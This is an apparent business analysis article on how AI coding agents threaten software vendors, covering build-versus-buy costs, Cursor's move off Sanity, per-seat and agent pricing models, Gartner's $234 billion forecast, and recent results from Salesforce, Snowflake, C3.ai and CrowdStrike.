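Rebuilding an existing program is the task closest to replacing a vendor, and it is easier than inventing one because the vendor has already worked out what the product should do. But the copy starts to go out of date immediately. In November, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a widely used program for moving data over the internet. Agents had rewritten curl's 185,000 lines of code as 340,000 lines in another programming language. In the roughly three weeks this took, Stenberg's project fixed over 200 bugs in the original, along with a few security holes. None of the copies had those fixes, and the project made another 200 the following month.

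A customer's copy of a vendor's product has the same problem. A small firm using a tenth of the features may not need most of the fixes, but it does need the security fixes. Michael Truell, who runs Cursor, has an interest in people writing software with AI, but he told Fortune (2025) that people who never look at the code are building on "shaky foundations", and that their software becomes more likely to fail as they add to it.

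### A five-year comparison

A firm might rent a product for $60,000 a year, or $300,000 over five years. Before agents, it could have built its own version for $300,000 and run it for another $60,000 a year. That would have cost $600,000 over the same five years, twice the price of renting, so most firms rented. The table adds three ways agents could change those costs.

| Option | Building | Running, per year | Five-year total |
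|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | – | $60,000 | $300,000 |
| In-house, before agents | $300,000 | $60,000 | $600,000 |
| In-house, both costs down by a sixth | $250,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| In-house, only building gets cheaper | $30,000 | $60,000 | $330,000 |
| In-house, both much cheaper | $30,000 | $40,000 | $230,000 |

The cut of a sixth comes from Demirer and colleagues' result for releases. If programmers publish 20 per cent more releases in the same hours, each release takes a sixth less labour. With only this average gain, building would still cost a firm much more than buying. To save money, the firm would need something like the 90 per cent cut in the last two rows, which is far above the average for professional teams. A cut that large is believable for a small product that an agent can copy, but much less so for a large one that dozens of people have to review.

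Even then, the firm has to get its running costs down. If building costs $30,000, the in-house version is cheaper only if running it costs less than (300,000 − 30,000)/5, or $54,000 a year. If building cost nothing, that limit would rise by only $6,000. With running costs budgeted at $40,000 a year, the firm could spend more than three times the planned $30,000 on building and still break even, but a 35 per cent overrun in running costs would wipe out the saving.

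The studies cover upkeep less than any other cost because they mostly count new code. Upkeep includes the agents' fees, which can be very high. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a report that Meta's heaviest user consumed 281 billion tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for, in 30 days. At list prices, this could have cost more than $1.4 million. Upkeep also includes risk. The in-house version saves $70,000 over five years, but a one-in-ten chance of a $700,000 data breach that the vendor would have prevented is an expected loss of the same amount.

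The vendor can also respond by cutting its price to $46,000 a year, which would match the in-house cost of $230,000. A customer that could plausibly build its own version might therefore get a discount of nearly a quarter without writing any code. This would be bad for the software company, as Altman said, but the customer would still be counted as an ordinary renewal.

### Cursor's three-day replacement

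The most discussed real case comes from Cursor itself. Until late 2025 its website ran on Sanity, a content management system that lets staff edit a site's text and pictures without touching the code. Lee Robinson, who managed Cursor's relations with programmers, moved all the site's content into text files stored alongside its code. According to Cursor's announcement of his talk, *Refactoring Legacy Codebases*, the job took three days, 344 requests to agents and $260.

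Henderson writes in *Why we migrated our marketing site out of a CMS* that Sanity had cost Cursor nearly $57,000 in one year. At that rate, the savings covered the agents' $260 in fees in under two days, though the $260 leaves out Robinson's time and any later upkeep. Robinson's main complaint was that his agents could change the code easily but had trouble reaching the text inside Sanity. *AI flattens interfaces and deepens foundations* quotes him as saying that "the cost of an abstraction has never been higher". Sanity was an abstraction because it sat between the programmer and the words on the page.

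Knut Melvær, who works in Sanity's marketing department, replied for the company in *You should never build a CMS*. He concedes that previews were clunky, that there were too many logins, and that agents could not easily get at the content. He also says that Cursor's delivery charges came largely from a video that Cursor should have hosted somewhere cheaper, so it could probably have cut part of its bill without leaving Sanity.

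Melvær's main argument is that Robinson had built another content management system rather than getting rid of the need for one. Cursor now had an image manager, controls on who could publish, a history of changes and translation tools. Melvær expected the list to grow within six months as people asked to schedule posts or undo old edits. He gives the examples of a price shown in three places on a site and a legal sentence worded slightly differently across 47 pages. Someone using text files has to find and change every copy, while Sanity can store the price once and show it everywhere.

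Melvær is right to argue about upkeep, because the five-year example depends on it. The legal sentence is a weaker example than he thinks. He assumes that the agent searches for exact text, but a language model can read 47 pages and recognise the same clause in different words. A better agent would be less help with his other points, which are that several people may need to edit the same page at once and that a regulated company may have to prove who approved a change.

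Melvær also writes that text files may be fine for a company like Cursor, which had about 50 developers, one website, designers who wrote code, and no need for chains of approval. This amounts to admitting that some of Sanity's customers were paying for more than they needed.

Cursor still rents software. It dropped one vendor but now relies more on two others: GitHub, which controls access and records changes, and Vercel, which runs the site. An investor trying to guess who loses from cheap code would have to work out which of the three was the thin layer.

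### Other firms that left or stayed

Several companies have done the same thing. Ona expected leaving Sanity to take two or three weeks, but it took six hours and cost a few dollars. Cosine's *From Contentful to Code* describes an agent moving the firm's site off Contentful, a Sanity competitor, in a single session. Ona and Cosine both sell coding agents, so these accounts are also advertisements. Sentry, which sells error-tracking software, moved 2,500 pages, according to *Sentry moved 2,500 page out of their CMS with Claude*. It was frustrated that agents could update half of its site instantly but couldn't update the rest.

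Cost was rarely the main reason. Henderson, whose team also left, tells readers to disregard cost, even though his vendor had quoted an extra $10,000 for AI features. He wanted speed, with agents that could work on the whole site. This doesn't quite fit Altman's account, in which software companies suffer because code is cheap. These vendors lost customers partly because agents could not use their products, and a vendor can fix that. Sanity soon released a better connection for agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for giving AI agents access to a service's data and functions. Melvær says the earlier version wasn't good enough when Robinson tried it.

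Other firms, including Vellum, kept Sanity. Vellum also gave each person on its marketing team an AI assistant set up with the company's writing rules. The web agency Bits&Letters still likes Sanity, and argues in *When AI can write your code, do you still need a CMS?* that the choice depends on who needs to change which parts of a site, and how quickly. Without a CMS, marketing staff who don't program would have to ask someone who does to fix every typo, or trust an AI agent to publish the correction.

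All of these cases involve websites, which are about the easiest software to replace. Their content is mostly text, and mistakes usually cause little more than embarrassment. A home-made payroll system would have to keep up with tax rules that change every year, and if it failed, people wouldn't get paid. The firms are also unusually well equipped to build their own software, and those whose replacements went badly had less reason to publish a blog post about it.

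Chen and Stratton's results suggest another reason for caution. A firm has to take engineers off its own products to build and maintain a replacement. It would give up little other work if agents had freed a lot of the engineers' time, but the typical adopter in the study was not finishing noticeably more work than before. Most companies therefore still have to weigh saving $60,000 on a subscription against whatever else their engineers could have done.

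### Cheap new competitors

A customer that doesn't want to build anything can still leave for a cheaper vendor, and agents make it easier for someone to start one. Altman gave an example in a September 2026 interview for Axios' *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"*. He had met a man who used GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, to make software that he sold to 50 people for about $500 a month. It did one task in a "tiny corner of this tiny industry". Altman said hiring engineers to write it would once have cost millions.

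If each of the 50 customers pays $500 a month, the man takes in $300,000 a year. A company that had spent even $2 million on engineers would have needed almost seven years of those sales to recover that, before paying for support, so no sensible company would have tried. By Altman's account, then, nobody was selling this software, which makes it a better example of a boom in software than of harm to existing vendors. The same goes for his other example, a computer game that he thought might appeal to a few thousand people. The 50 customers may have stopped paying for something else, such as a general-purpose program that did the task badly, but Altman did not mention it.

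The threat is greater when a newcomer copies a product that already sells well, because it can spread the upkeep over many customers, while a customer building for itself has to cover it alone. In the five-year example, a single customer needed $230,000 to build and run its own version. A new vendor might build the same product for $30,000 and spend $200,000 a year on upkeep, five times as much as the single customer, because it has 50 customers to support. Its five-year cost would be $1.03 million, or about $4,100 per customer per year, compared with the $60,000 the established vendor charges. The newcomer also has to find customers and persuade them to trust it, which may cost more than building the software did, but the price gap leaves plenty of money for that.

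In a market like that, something other than code lets the established vendor charge $60,000. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* lists things agents can't easily copy, including private data, regulatory compliance, payments built into the product, and networks that get more useful as more people join. A vendor with none of these is in trouble if a competent competitor appears. One that has them can use agents to add features as cheaply as the newcomer can, as software companies told Altman before his TBPN interview.

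App stores offer the best large-scale evidence so far on whether new software takes customers from old. Demirer and colleagues found that new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions also increased sharply. But each month's new apps together attracted no more use in their first three months than earlier, smaller batches had. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 per cent. If new apps had been taking many users from established ones, total use of the new apps should have risen.

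The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps are bad or people just haven't found them. Their data stop in early 2026, before the newest models, and leave out business software, which is how the man in Altman's account makes his money. On Android, they count an app with 100 downloads or fewer as having failed to find an audience. That could include a product with 50 customers that earns $300,000 a year, so download counts could miss the kind of business Altman described.

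Business registrations also don't show whether software is now cheap enough for customers to build their own. Americans formed more than 3 million new businesses in the first half of 2026, a record for those months, but Axios traces the boom to the Covid pandemic, before these AI tools existed. Axios, which has a commercial agreement with OpenAI, also doubts that many people have the time or skill to start a company with AI.

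The man Altman described is unlikely to lose many customers to software they build themselves. Each pays him about $6,000 a year, and few could maintain even a small program for less. Another person with the same idea and tools is a bigger threat, because they could charge half as much and still take in $150,000 a year from the same 50 customers.

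## What happens to per-seat pricing when agents do the work?

When agents do the work, a customer can keep a vendor's software but pay for fewer seats. Vendors are trying to make up the difference by charging for what the agents do. This can replace the lost revenue, but probably with less profit, because each action uses computing time that the vendor pays for. Salesforce says that its seats are holding up and that customers are using its agents more, but it has stopped publishing its revenue from them.

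### Why sales grew with headcount

Per-seat pricing suited vendors and customers while people did all the work. The number of employees with accounts was easy to count and roughly indicated how much a customer used the software. A customer that hired 50 salespeople bought 50 more seats without the vendor having to sell it anything new. Each extra seat cost the vendor little to serve, so most of the added revenue was profit. *Gartner warns agentic AI threatens $234bn SaaS spend* (Mitchell, 2026) describes this growth with user numbers as one of the core assumptions behind the SaaS market.

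An agent doesn't need a separate account for each person whose work it does. Suppose three clerks spend their days copying details from emails into a customer database. An agent could read the emails and update the database through a single connection, while one clerk checks the doubtful cases. The firm would keep the database but need only one seat instead of three.

This danger differs from the one Altman described in New Delhi, which started with software becoming easy to create. A vendor can lose seats even if nobody can copy its product. Systems of record are exposed too, since a large firm may have thousands of employees who log in mainly to enter or look up data.

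### The same revenue, less profit

Suppose a vendor sells a customer 1,000 seats at $1,200 each per year. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, is 80 per cent, so each seat costs the vendor $240 a year. The customer then cuts to 700 seats and has the vendor's agents do the rest of the work. The agents take 3.6 million actions a year, and the vendor charges $0.10 per action and pays $0.04 for computing.

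| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from seats | $1,200,000 | $840,000 |
| Revenue from agents | – | $360,000 |
| Total revenue | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Cost of serving seats | $240,000 | $168,000 |
| Cost of running agents | – | $144,000 |
| Gross profit | $960,000 | $888,000 |

Revenue is unchanged, but gross profit falls by 7.5 per cent and the margin drops from 80 to 74 per cent. The real result could be worse, because the table's figures depend on serving costs falling in proportion to the number of seats. If the vendor has to store the same data and keep the same support staff, gross profit falls to $816,000.

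If cheaper AI cut the cost of an action from $0.04 to $0.02, the vendor's gross profit would return to $960,000. But competitors' costs would probably fall too, and if competition then pushed the price down to $0.08, gross profit would fall back to $888,000.

The vendor does much worse if the customer buys agents from another company. Unless the vendor charges a fee for outside agents' access, its revenue and gross profit would both fall by 30 per cent, to $840,000 and $672,000 respectively.

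These numbers also give vendors some reason for hope. If the 300 people who lost their seats each cost the customer $60,000 a year and have left the firm, the customer saves $18 million in wages and spends $360,000 on agents. The vendor could charge five times as much per action and the customer would still be more than $16 million better off. The risk that another company will offer an equally good agent for less keeps the vendor from doing so.

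### Four ways to charge for the same work

Customer service has the clearest prices, because a query is easy to count. Salesforce launched its agent platform, Agentforce, in 2024 at $2 per conversation, and in May 2025 it added a price of $0.10 per action, such as looking up an order. Fin, a customer-service agent that went on sale in 2023, cost $0.99 for each query it resolved. Salesforce has since bought the company behind Fin for $3.6 billion, according to *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026). Large customers often negotiate discounts from these list prices.

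The prices are easier to compare when applied to the same work. A hypothetical retailer gets 10,000 customer queries a month. In a good month, its agent takes six actions per query and resolves 60 per cent of them. In a bad month, perhaps after a faulty update, it takes nine actions per query and resolves 40 per cent. The table uses the three list prices and, for comparison, a made-up contract for 50 seats at $120 each a month. Each action again costs the vendor $0.04, and the table excludes the vendor's other costs.

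| Pricing | Bill, good month | Bill, bad month | Vendor's profit, good month | Vendor's profit, bad month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per seat | $6,000 | $6,000 | $3,600 | $2,400 |
| Per action | $6,000 | $9,000 | $3,600 | $5,400 |
| Per conversation | $20,000 | $20,000 | $17,600 | $16,400 |
| Per resolved query | $5,940 | $3,960 | $3,540 | $360 |

Per-action pricing rewards the vendor for a worse agent. In the bad month, the retailer pays 50 per cent more and gets a third fewer queries resolved, so the cost of each resolved query rises from $1 to $2.25. A vendor that deliberately made its agent worse would eventually lose customers, but it has little reason to quickly fix an agent that takes nine steps to do a job that needs six.

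Per-conversation pricing is easier for the retailer to budget for, since it knows roughly how many customers will write in. But the retailer pays the full $2 even when a conversation doesn't resolve the customer's problem. That price is also high for simple questions, because $2 would buy 20 actions at $0.10 each.

Outcome pricing, or payment for results, moves most of this risk to the vendor, whose profit almost disappears in the bad month. Both sides have to agree on what counts as a result. Fin has counted a query as resolved if the customer said the answer helped or left without asking for more help, which can include someone who gave up in annoyance. Outcome pricing can also be unfair to the vendor, since an agent may fail only because the retailer's help pages are out of date. It is harder to use for a sale, which may take months and depend on the product, the salesperson and the economy.

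If queries double in December, the retailer's bill doubles under every method except per-seat pricing, so a retailer worried about its bill might limit use of the agent just when customers most need it. Under per-seat pricing, the vendor's costs double while its revenue stays the same.

Many of these risks are smaller when a company combines pricing methods, such as by charging a fixed fee for a certain amount of use and an extra fee for anything beyond it. Robin Washington, Salesforce's president and chief operating and financial officer, said in February that the company would have "a hybrid model", in which some charges are based on use but seats are still a key part of its growth, according to CRN's *Salesforce Q4 Earnings*.

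A vendor can also include the agents in a more expensive seat. In the 1,000-seat example, it would have to charge about $1,817 for each of the remaining 700 seats to cover the agents' costs and keep its gross profit at $960,000. The price of a seat would rise by half, but the customer's total bill would rise by only 6 per cent. Washington said that new bookings for two such Salesforce packages, Agentforce 1 Edition and Agentforce for Apps, had nearly tripled in a quarter. Unlimited use is a risk for the vendor, because a customer whose agents did twice as much work would cost it another $144,000 a year and pay nothing extra.

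### Gartner's $234 billion

Gartner (2026), a company that advises businesses on technology, made the most widely quoted estimate of how much money is at stake. On 1 July, it forecast that agents would put up to $234 billion of spending on business applications at risk between then and 2030, or roughly 20 per cent of what businesses spend on applications sold as SaaS.

Gartner uses "exposed" to mean that an agent could do work across several systems and spare people from opening each one. It calls this "agentic arbitrage". A salesperson preparing a quotation might now look up the customer in one program, the stock in another and the discount rules in a third, with a seat in each. An agent could collect all of this and return a finished quotation. The firm would still need the three systems, but it might not want to pay all three vendors for a seat, and some of the money could go to whoever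 supplied the agent. The page for Gartner's webinar *SaaSpocalypse* (2026) describes this as value moving from older providers to systems built around AI.

Exposed spending is therefore not necessarily lost. In the 1,000-seat example, $360,000 was exposed, and the vendor kept all of it by selling its own agents. George Brocklehurst, the Gartner managing vice president responsible for the forecast, expects new companies to take some of the exposed money and established vendors to take the rest from their own older products.

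This is also why Gartner doesn't expect SaaS to disappear. Brocklehurst said it "will emerge in a different form." Agents need somewhere to keep a firm's records and its knowledge of its customers, and vendors that hold both can charge for them. The part designed for people loses value. OODA Loop's *Agentic AI puts $234B in enterprise SaaS spending at risk, Gartner says* quotes him as saying that buyers had long judged software on its interface, and that "all that depreciates" once agents are the main users. Gartner still expects software spending to grow by roughly 12 per cent through 2030, according to Channel Dive.

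The $234 billion figure is less reliable than its precision suggests. If it is 20 per cent of the total, the total is $1.17 trillion, but the statement doesn't make clear whether that is one year's spending or several years' combined. Gartner doesn't explain how it calculated the figure. It had already used the same figure in the March webinar, so the July statement was not new confirmation. Gartner also sells advice to the software companies it is warning.

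In an earlier forecast, Gartner (2025) estimated that, in its best case, agents could generate about 30 per cent of business application revenue by 2035, or more than $450 billion, up from 2 per cent in 2025. If both forecasts came true, the industry could earn more from agents than the amount it had at risk, though the gains might not go to the companies whose revenue was at risk.

### Salesforce's agentic work units

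Salesforce is the obvious place to look for evidence, since it sells both seats and agents. It used to publish Agentforce's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of the subscriptions in force at the end of each quarter. *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company left this figure out of its 2 December results after giving it in each of the four previous quarters. Salesforce pointed investors to a count of "agentic work units" instead.

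| Quarter ending | Agentforce annual recurring revenue | Agentic work units |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | About $1.2 billion | 1.6 billion |
| July 2026 | Over $1.5 billion | 3.2 billion, later restated as 4 billion |
| October 2026 | Not published | 7.2 billion |

Even the published figures are hard to compare. In the July quarter, Salesforce widened its definition of Agentforce revenue to include its other AI products and Slackbot, an assistant in Slack, so part of that quarter's growth may have come from the new definition. It then changed how it counted work units. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) gives the restated figure of 4 billion. On the restated basis, work units grew by 80 per cent in the October quarter.

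The unit is small. Salesforce's *What is an Agentic Work Unit (AWU)?* calls it "one discrete task accomplished by an AI agent" and says this can be a prompt processed, a chain of reasoning completed or a tool used. Suppose a customer asks where a parcel is. The agent processes the question, looks up the order and checks with the delivery company. On a plain reading of the definition, that is at least three units, whether or not the parcel arrives. If the agent misunderstands and the customer has to ask again, the count rises further.

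Salesforce's *The Agentic Work Unit*, the post that introduced the measure, argues that the work unit is better than a token count, which only measures how much an AI "talks". This is fair, since an agent can use many tokens and achieve nothing. But the work unit has a milder form of the same problem, because it counts steps whether or not they helped anyone. Axios' *Salesforce takes on "tokenmaxxing"* (2026) warned in April that it could become another vanity metric. Salesforce wrote the formula and sets the benchmarks, and no outsider audits the result.

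The count also doesn't measure price. Agentforce's recurring revenue in April was about $300 million a quarter, or 19 cents per work unit. By July it was about $375 million a quarter, or 12 cents per unit on the original count and 9 cents on the restated one. These figures are rough because they divide the value of contracts at the end of a quarter by the whole quarter's activity, and they include work in Slack for which customers may pay nothing extra. Still, revenue grew much more slowly than use.

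If Salesforce had still been earning 9 cents per unit in October, Agentforce's recurring revenue would have been about $2.7 billion. With its shares already down for the year, Salesforce would have had every reason to announce that figure, so revenue per unit probably fell again. If so, revenue grew by less than the 80 per cent increase in work, though this needn't be bad for Salesforce if each unit also became cheaper to produce.

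Salesforce hasn't explained in detail why it dropped the figure. Faisal suggests that bundling agents into ordinary licences has made their revenue harder to separate. If a customer pays $1,817 for a seat that includes agents, deciding how much of that is "agent revenue" is partly arbitrary. Salesforce had already moved towards reporting agent and licence revenue together at the start of its financial year, when it reorganised its published revenue into two broad categories, one of them called "Agentforce Apps", on the grounds that Agentforce was now part of every application (Salesforce, 2026). In September it removed "Agentforce" from the names of its top products, as Dina (2026) reported in *Salesforce drops 'Agentforce' from product names*.

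But the bundling didn't begin in October, and Salesforce produced a figure in July. Semafor, which Faisal credits with noticing the change, pointed out that companies usually stop publishing a number when it no longer helps their story. Neither explanation shows that Agentforce's revenue fell. The new categories make the worry about seats harder to test because they combine the two figures that need comparing, revenue from people's accounts and revenue from agents.

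### Are seats "durable"?

On the same day, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, told analysts that the seats customers buy for their employees were "durable". Washington had said in February that the number of seats was growing, both year over year and quarter over quarter. That growth would be surprising if agents were already replacing large numbers of Salesforce's users.

Revenue growth doesn't show whether a company is selling more seats, because acquisitions and higher prices can raise revenue even when the number of seats falls. Salesforce's revenue grew by 13 per cent in the October quarter, but $470 million of that revenue came from Informatica, which Salesforce had bought, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026).

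A vendor's total seat count can also grow while customers that adopt agents cut theirs. Suppose a vendor has ten customers with 1,000 seats each. Three of them bring in agents and cut back to 700 seats, while the vendor sells 1,500 seats to new customers. Its total rises from 10,000 to 10,600, and it can truthfully report growth of 6 per cent, although every customer that adopted agents now pays for 30 per cent fewer seats. Detecting this would require seat counts for existing customers, split by how much they use agents, which software companies rarely publish.

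Microsoft is one of the few large vendors that report their total number of seats. It told investors in January 2026 that businesses were paying for more than 450 million seats of Microsoft 365, its office software, 6 per cent more than a year earlier. Much of the growth came from small businesses and front-line workers such as shop staff, who tend to have cheaper accounts. Office software is also a weak test of whether agents reduce seat numbers, since an employee who stops using a sales database still needs email.

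Benioff also said in August that agents' calls to Salesforce's applications, through MCP and typed commands, had risen sixfold. *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says 'Apps Are Not Dying'* (Millward, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We're told agents accessing our system would kill apps—well, actually, usage is exploding." The figure is good evidence that customers still need the data in Salesforce. But it doesn't show that people are keeping their accounts, since agents can use the software more while people use it less. Huang's argument in February has the same weakness.

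S&P Global (2026) reports that about half of recent Agentforce bookings came from existing customers expanding their use. This is encouraging for Salesforce, because customers who buy more presumably find the product useful, but it would be less encouraging if they were cutting seats to pay for it.

In the post that introduced the work unit, Salesforce boasts that its own support agents handle 96 per cent of cases without a person. This is awkward for Benioff because a customer that managed the same would have little use for most of its support seats, unless it moved the staff to other work in Salesforce or used the savings to answer many more queries.

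Benioff also said Salesforce had "extended contract duration across all segments". Longer contracts keep seat revenue in the accounts for longer, even if fewer people log in.

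## Which software companies have lost, and which have gained?

Snowflake and the security company CrowdStrike have gained from AI, Salesforce is still growing but has disappointed investors, and C3.ai has lost more than a quarter of its revenue in a year. Altman's distinction between thin layers and systems of record explains only part of these differences. Neither Snowflake nor CrowdStrike is mainly a system of record, and most of C3.ai's decline came before the software sell-off, when its sales team was in disarray.

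### What makes a layer thin?

Altman never defined a "thinner layer" in the TBPN interview, and the system-of-record defence came from SaaS companies, which naturally hoped it was true.

One way to apply the distinction is to ask what a customer would still lack if it had a perfect, well-maintained copy of the vendor's code. If the product turns payroll data into a chart of who is on holiday, the customer would lack nothing. If the product is the payroll system itself, the customer would still need the salary records, the connection to the bank and someone responsible for tax mistakes, and if it is Uber's app, the customer would still need drivers.

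### Six kinds of protection

Holding a firm's authoritative data protects a vendor because the whole firm relies on that data. A company that leaves Salesforce has to move years of customer records, check that none are missing, and reconnect every other program that reads them. Agents can do much of this work, which makes leaving easier. Customers can also keep their records where they are and spend new money elsewhere. *Software is Dead?!* (2026), an analysis by the investment firm Activant, describes a risk that AI companies building on top of systems of record will capture the industry's growth.

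A customer that leaves a vendor can take its own customer list but not the vendor's proprietary data. Thomson Reuters' legal database combines public court rulings with its editors' proprietary summaries of them, but an agent could read the rulings and write new summaries. An agent could not work out from public sources what thousands of companies pay their accountants, so a payroll vendor that has those figures is safer.

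Regulation helps vendors that already comply with the law and have passed security audits. An agent can read a new rule and change the code the same day, which makes it easier for a small competitor to keep up. But an agent can't hold a licence or pay a fine, and a cautious finance director may pay extra for a vendor that can.

Network effects protect Uber because having more drivers attracts passengers, which in turn attracts more drivers. Many passengers open only one app because checking several is a nuisance, but an agent could get prices from Uber and three competitors before every trip. A competitor with far fewer drivers could then win the trip whenever it had the nearest car.

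Some vendors also process their customers' payments. Suppose the dental practice from earlier pays $1,440 a year for its appointment book and takes $800,000 a year from patients by card through the same program. If the vendor keeps 0.5 per cent of that after paying the banks, it earns another $4,000. If a competitor gave its software away, the vendor could do the same and still keep nearly three quarters of its income from the practice. An agent could weaken this protection by finding a cheaper card processor, although the new processor would want to check the practice's finances first.

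Habit is probably the weakest protection. Staff who have used the same screens for ten years don't want to learn new ones, but an agent doesn't depend on familiar screens, and people who work through one may never see them. Salesforce has already accepted some of this by introducing ChatGPTforce in December, a plugin that lets salespeople update their records by talking to ChatGPT. Wheatley reports that Salesforce's product marketing chief, Desiree Motamedi, stressed that customers' existing permissions and workflows would still apply. The plugin leaves Salesforce in control of the records but gives OpenAI the direct contact with users.

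### Results for the October quarter

These four companies' figures all cover the three months to 31 October 2026.

| Company | Main business | Revenue | Change in a year | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake | Storing and analysing data | $1.74 billion | +43% | Product gross margin fell from 76% to 72.6% |
| CrowdStrike | Cybersecurity | $1.58 billion | +28% | Net new subscription revenue rose 58% |
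| Salesforce | Customer records | $11.63 billion | +13% | Free cash flow fell 33% |
| C3.ai | AI applications for business | $53.2 million | –29% | Withdrew its annual forecast |

This is a lopsided test of Altman's distinction. Many thin products, such as whatever the customers of Altman's one-man software business used before, come from small private companies that don't publish results. Large listed companies have usually survived long enough to acquire at least one kind of protection.

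### Snowflake

Companies use Snowflake to combine and analyse data from many programs. Its product revenue, which excludes services such as consulting, grew by 45 per cent, up from 29 per cent a year earlier. In *AI软件股冰火两重天，华尔街担忧SaaS被颠覆*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) notes that growth had sped up for four quarters in a row. Snowflake's net revenue retention was 129 per cent, which means that existing customers now spent $129, on average, for every $100 they had spent a year earlier.

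Snowflake charges mainly for computing and storage, so it earns more when agents run more queries. An agent looking for late-paying customers who have also complained might search the billing data, then the support messages, then repeat both searches with different wording. A vendor that charges per seat would earn nothing from the extra searches.

Snowflake's growth is less profitable than its old business. According to the published figures, product revenue rose by about $520 million and the gross profit on it by about $340 million. Each extra dollar of revenue brought in about 65 cents of gross profit, compared with an average of 76 cents a year earlier. Gross profit still grew by about 39 per cent. Snowflake's managers told investors that they were putting adoption of AI products ahead of gross margin, according to 金融界's *Snowflake(SNOW.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

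EconoTimes' *Snowflake Raises Fiscal 2027 Product-Revenue Guidance to $6.232 Billion* (2026) reports that Snowflake lowered its gross margin forecast for the year but raised its operating margin forecast to 15 per cent. Operating margin also subtracts salaries, marketing and other overheads, so Snowflake must expect sales to grow faster than those costs.

Snowflake doesn't fit neatly into either of Altman's groups. It holds a lot of data, but much of it is copied from customers' systems of record. Its success suggests that a vendor can benefit from agents without holding the authoritative version of the data, if it has what the agents need and charges when they use it.

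### Salesforce

Salesforce is a much clearer example of a system of record. Excluding Informatica, its revenue grew by about 9 per cent, a fifth of the growth rate of Snowflake's product revenue. But Salesforce is nearly seven times as large, and large companies usually grow more slowly.

Salesforce upset investors by forecasting growth of 8 to 10 per cent for the next quarter. Much of the slowdown from 13 per cent comes from its acquisition of Informatica, whose sales will now be in the previous year's figures too and so will no longer inflate the growth rate. Analysts could allow for this, but they still expected $12.34 billion, about 1 per cent more than the middle of Salesforce's range. Salesforce expected exchange rates to cost it about $50 million.

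Net income fell by 2.5 per cent, but AI is unlikely to be the main reason. Xinhua reports that the operating margin rose from 21.3 to 22.8 per cent, so operating profit rose by roughly a fifth. The fall in net income therefore came from items recorded after operating profit, such as interest, tax, and gains or losses on investments. The fall in free cash flow is more worrying, although one quarter's cash flow can depend on when large customers pay.

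Slower hiring is harder to rule out. A customer that doesn't replace 50 departing salespeople needs 50 fewer seats, whether or not an agent took over their work. The number of seats per salesperson would help show whether slower hiring or agents caused the drop. If a customer goes from 1,000 salespeople and 1,000 seats to 950 of each, slower hiring is enough to explain it. If it still has 1,000 salespeople but only 700 seats, agents are a more likely explanation. This comparison would still miss customers that stopped hiring because they had agents.

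Salesforce's results so far fit the milder half of Altman's prediction. The company has not shrunk, and its records are still useful to customers. The results also show that having a system of record doesn't guarantee the kind of growth that would make a software company "incredibly valuable", as Altman put it.

### C3.ai

C3.ai is the clearest loser of the four, although it has sold AI to businesses for years. Its older products included ready-made applications for particular industries. In December it withdrew its forecast for the year and said it would stop selling its older platform and applications separately, according to Reuters' *C3.ai withdraws full-year forecast as it shifts to new C3 Code* (2026). Its main product is now C3 Code, which builds, tests and launches business applications from a plain description.

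Thomas Siebel, the company's founder and chief executive, called the switch the most important change to its business model since he founded it. The timing of the losses suggests a cause other than the one Altman predicted, although they seem at first to fit his prediction, since a catalogue of ready-made applications is worth less if customers can describe an application and get it.

| Quarter ending | C3.ai's revenue |
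|---|---|
| April 2025 | $108.7 million |
| July 2025 | About $70.3 million |
| October 2025 | $75.1 million |
| July 2026 | $52.4 million |
| October 2026 | $53.2 million |

About two thirds of the fall happened in the quarter to July 2025, half a year before Anthropic released Claude Cowork. In the previous quarter, revenue had grown by 26 per cent from a year earlier. Constellation Research's *C3 AI cuts Q1 revenue outlook, revamps sales org* (2025) reports that Siebel called the July sales results "completely unacceptable". He blamed his own ill health, which had kept him from taking part in sales as much as he used to, and a reorganisation that had disrupted the sales team.

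Siebel had an interest in blaming problems that he could say were over. The company shrank by another 30 per cent between October 2025 and July 2026, after the reorganisation, and AI may have contributed to that. One possible sign is the fall in revenue from customers who pay C3.ai to build planned features sooner. *Turnaround on track* (2026), the company's results for the July quarter, shows that this revenue fell from $8.7 million to $1.8 million in a year, which accounts for nearly two fifths of the company's lost revenue over the same period. Coding agents may have made customers less willing to pay for extra programming, but a company that is losing customers would also sell less of it.

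C3.ai also cut 26 per cent of its staff in 2026. 中财网's *C3.ai转型AI编码工具撤回全年指引 股价暴跌超25%* (2026) describes the cuts and the move to C3 Code as parts of the same overhaul. This links the cuts to AI as a product C3.ai sells, but is not evidence that agents took over the employees' work.

C3 AI's revenue was slightly higher in October 2026 than in July, so the decline may have ended. With C3 Code, the company now competes more directly with Anthropic and OpenAI, whose coding agents many programmers already use.

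### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike protects companies' computers from cyberattacks. Its subscriptions were worth $6.26 billion a year at the end of October, up 27 per cent, according to secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026), a summary of the company's stock-exchange filing. CrowdStrike's shares had risen 133 per cent in 2026 by early December.

AI has helped CrowdStrike because it makes cyberattacks easier and because companies that give agents access to their data need to control what the agents do. Analyst Rustam Kanga told MarketWatch that investors changed their minds about security companies after Anthropic released Mythos, an AI model.

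Direct income from protecting AI agents is still small. 24/7 Wall St. reports that CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said its product for this, Falcon Guardian, passed $100 million in annual subscriptions in its first year. CrowdStrike added about $1.3 billion of annual subscriptions in the same year, so Guardian could account for only about a thirteenth of the growth. Kurtz also credited customers buying more of their security from one company. Some of the rest probably came from fear of AI-powered attacks, but the accounts don't separate that from ordinary demand.

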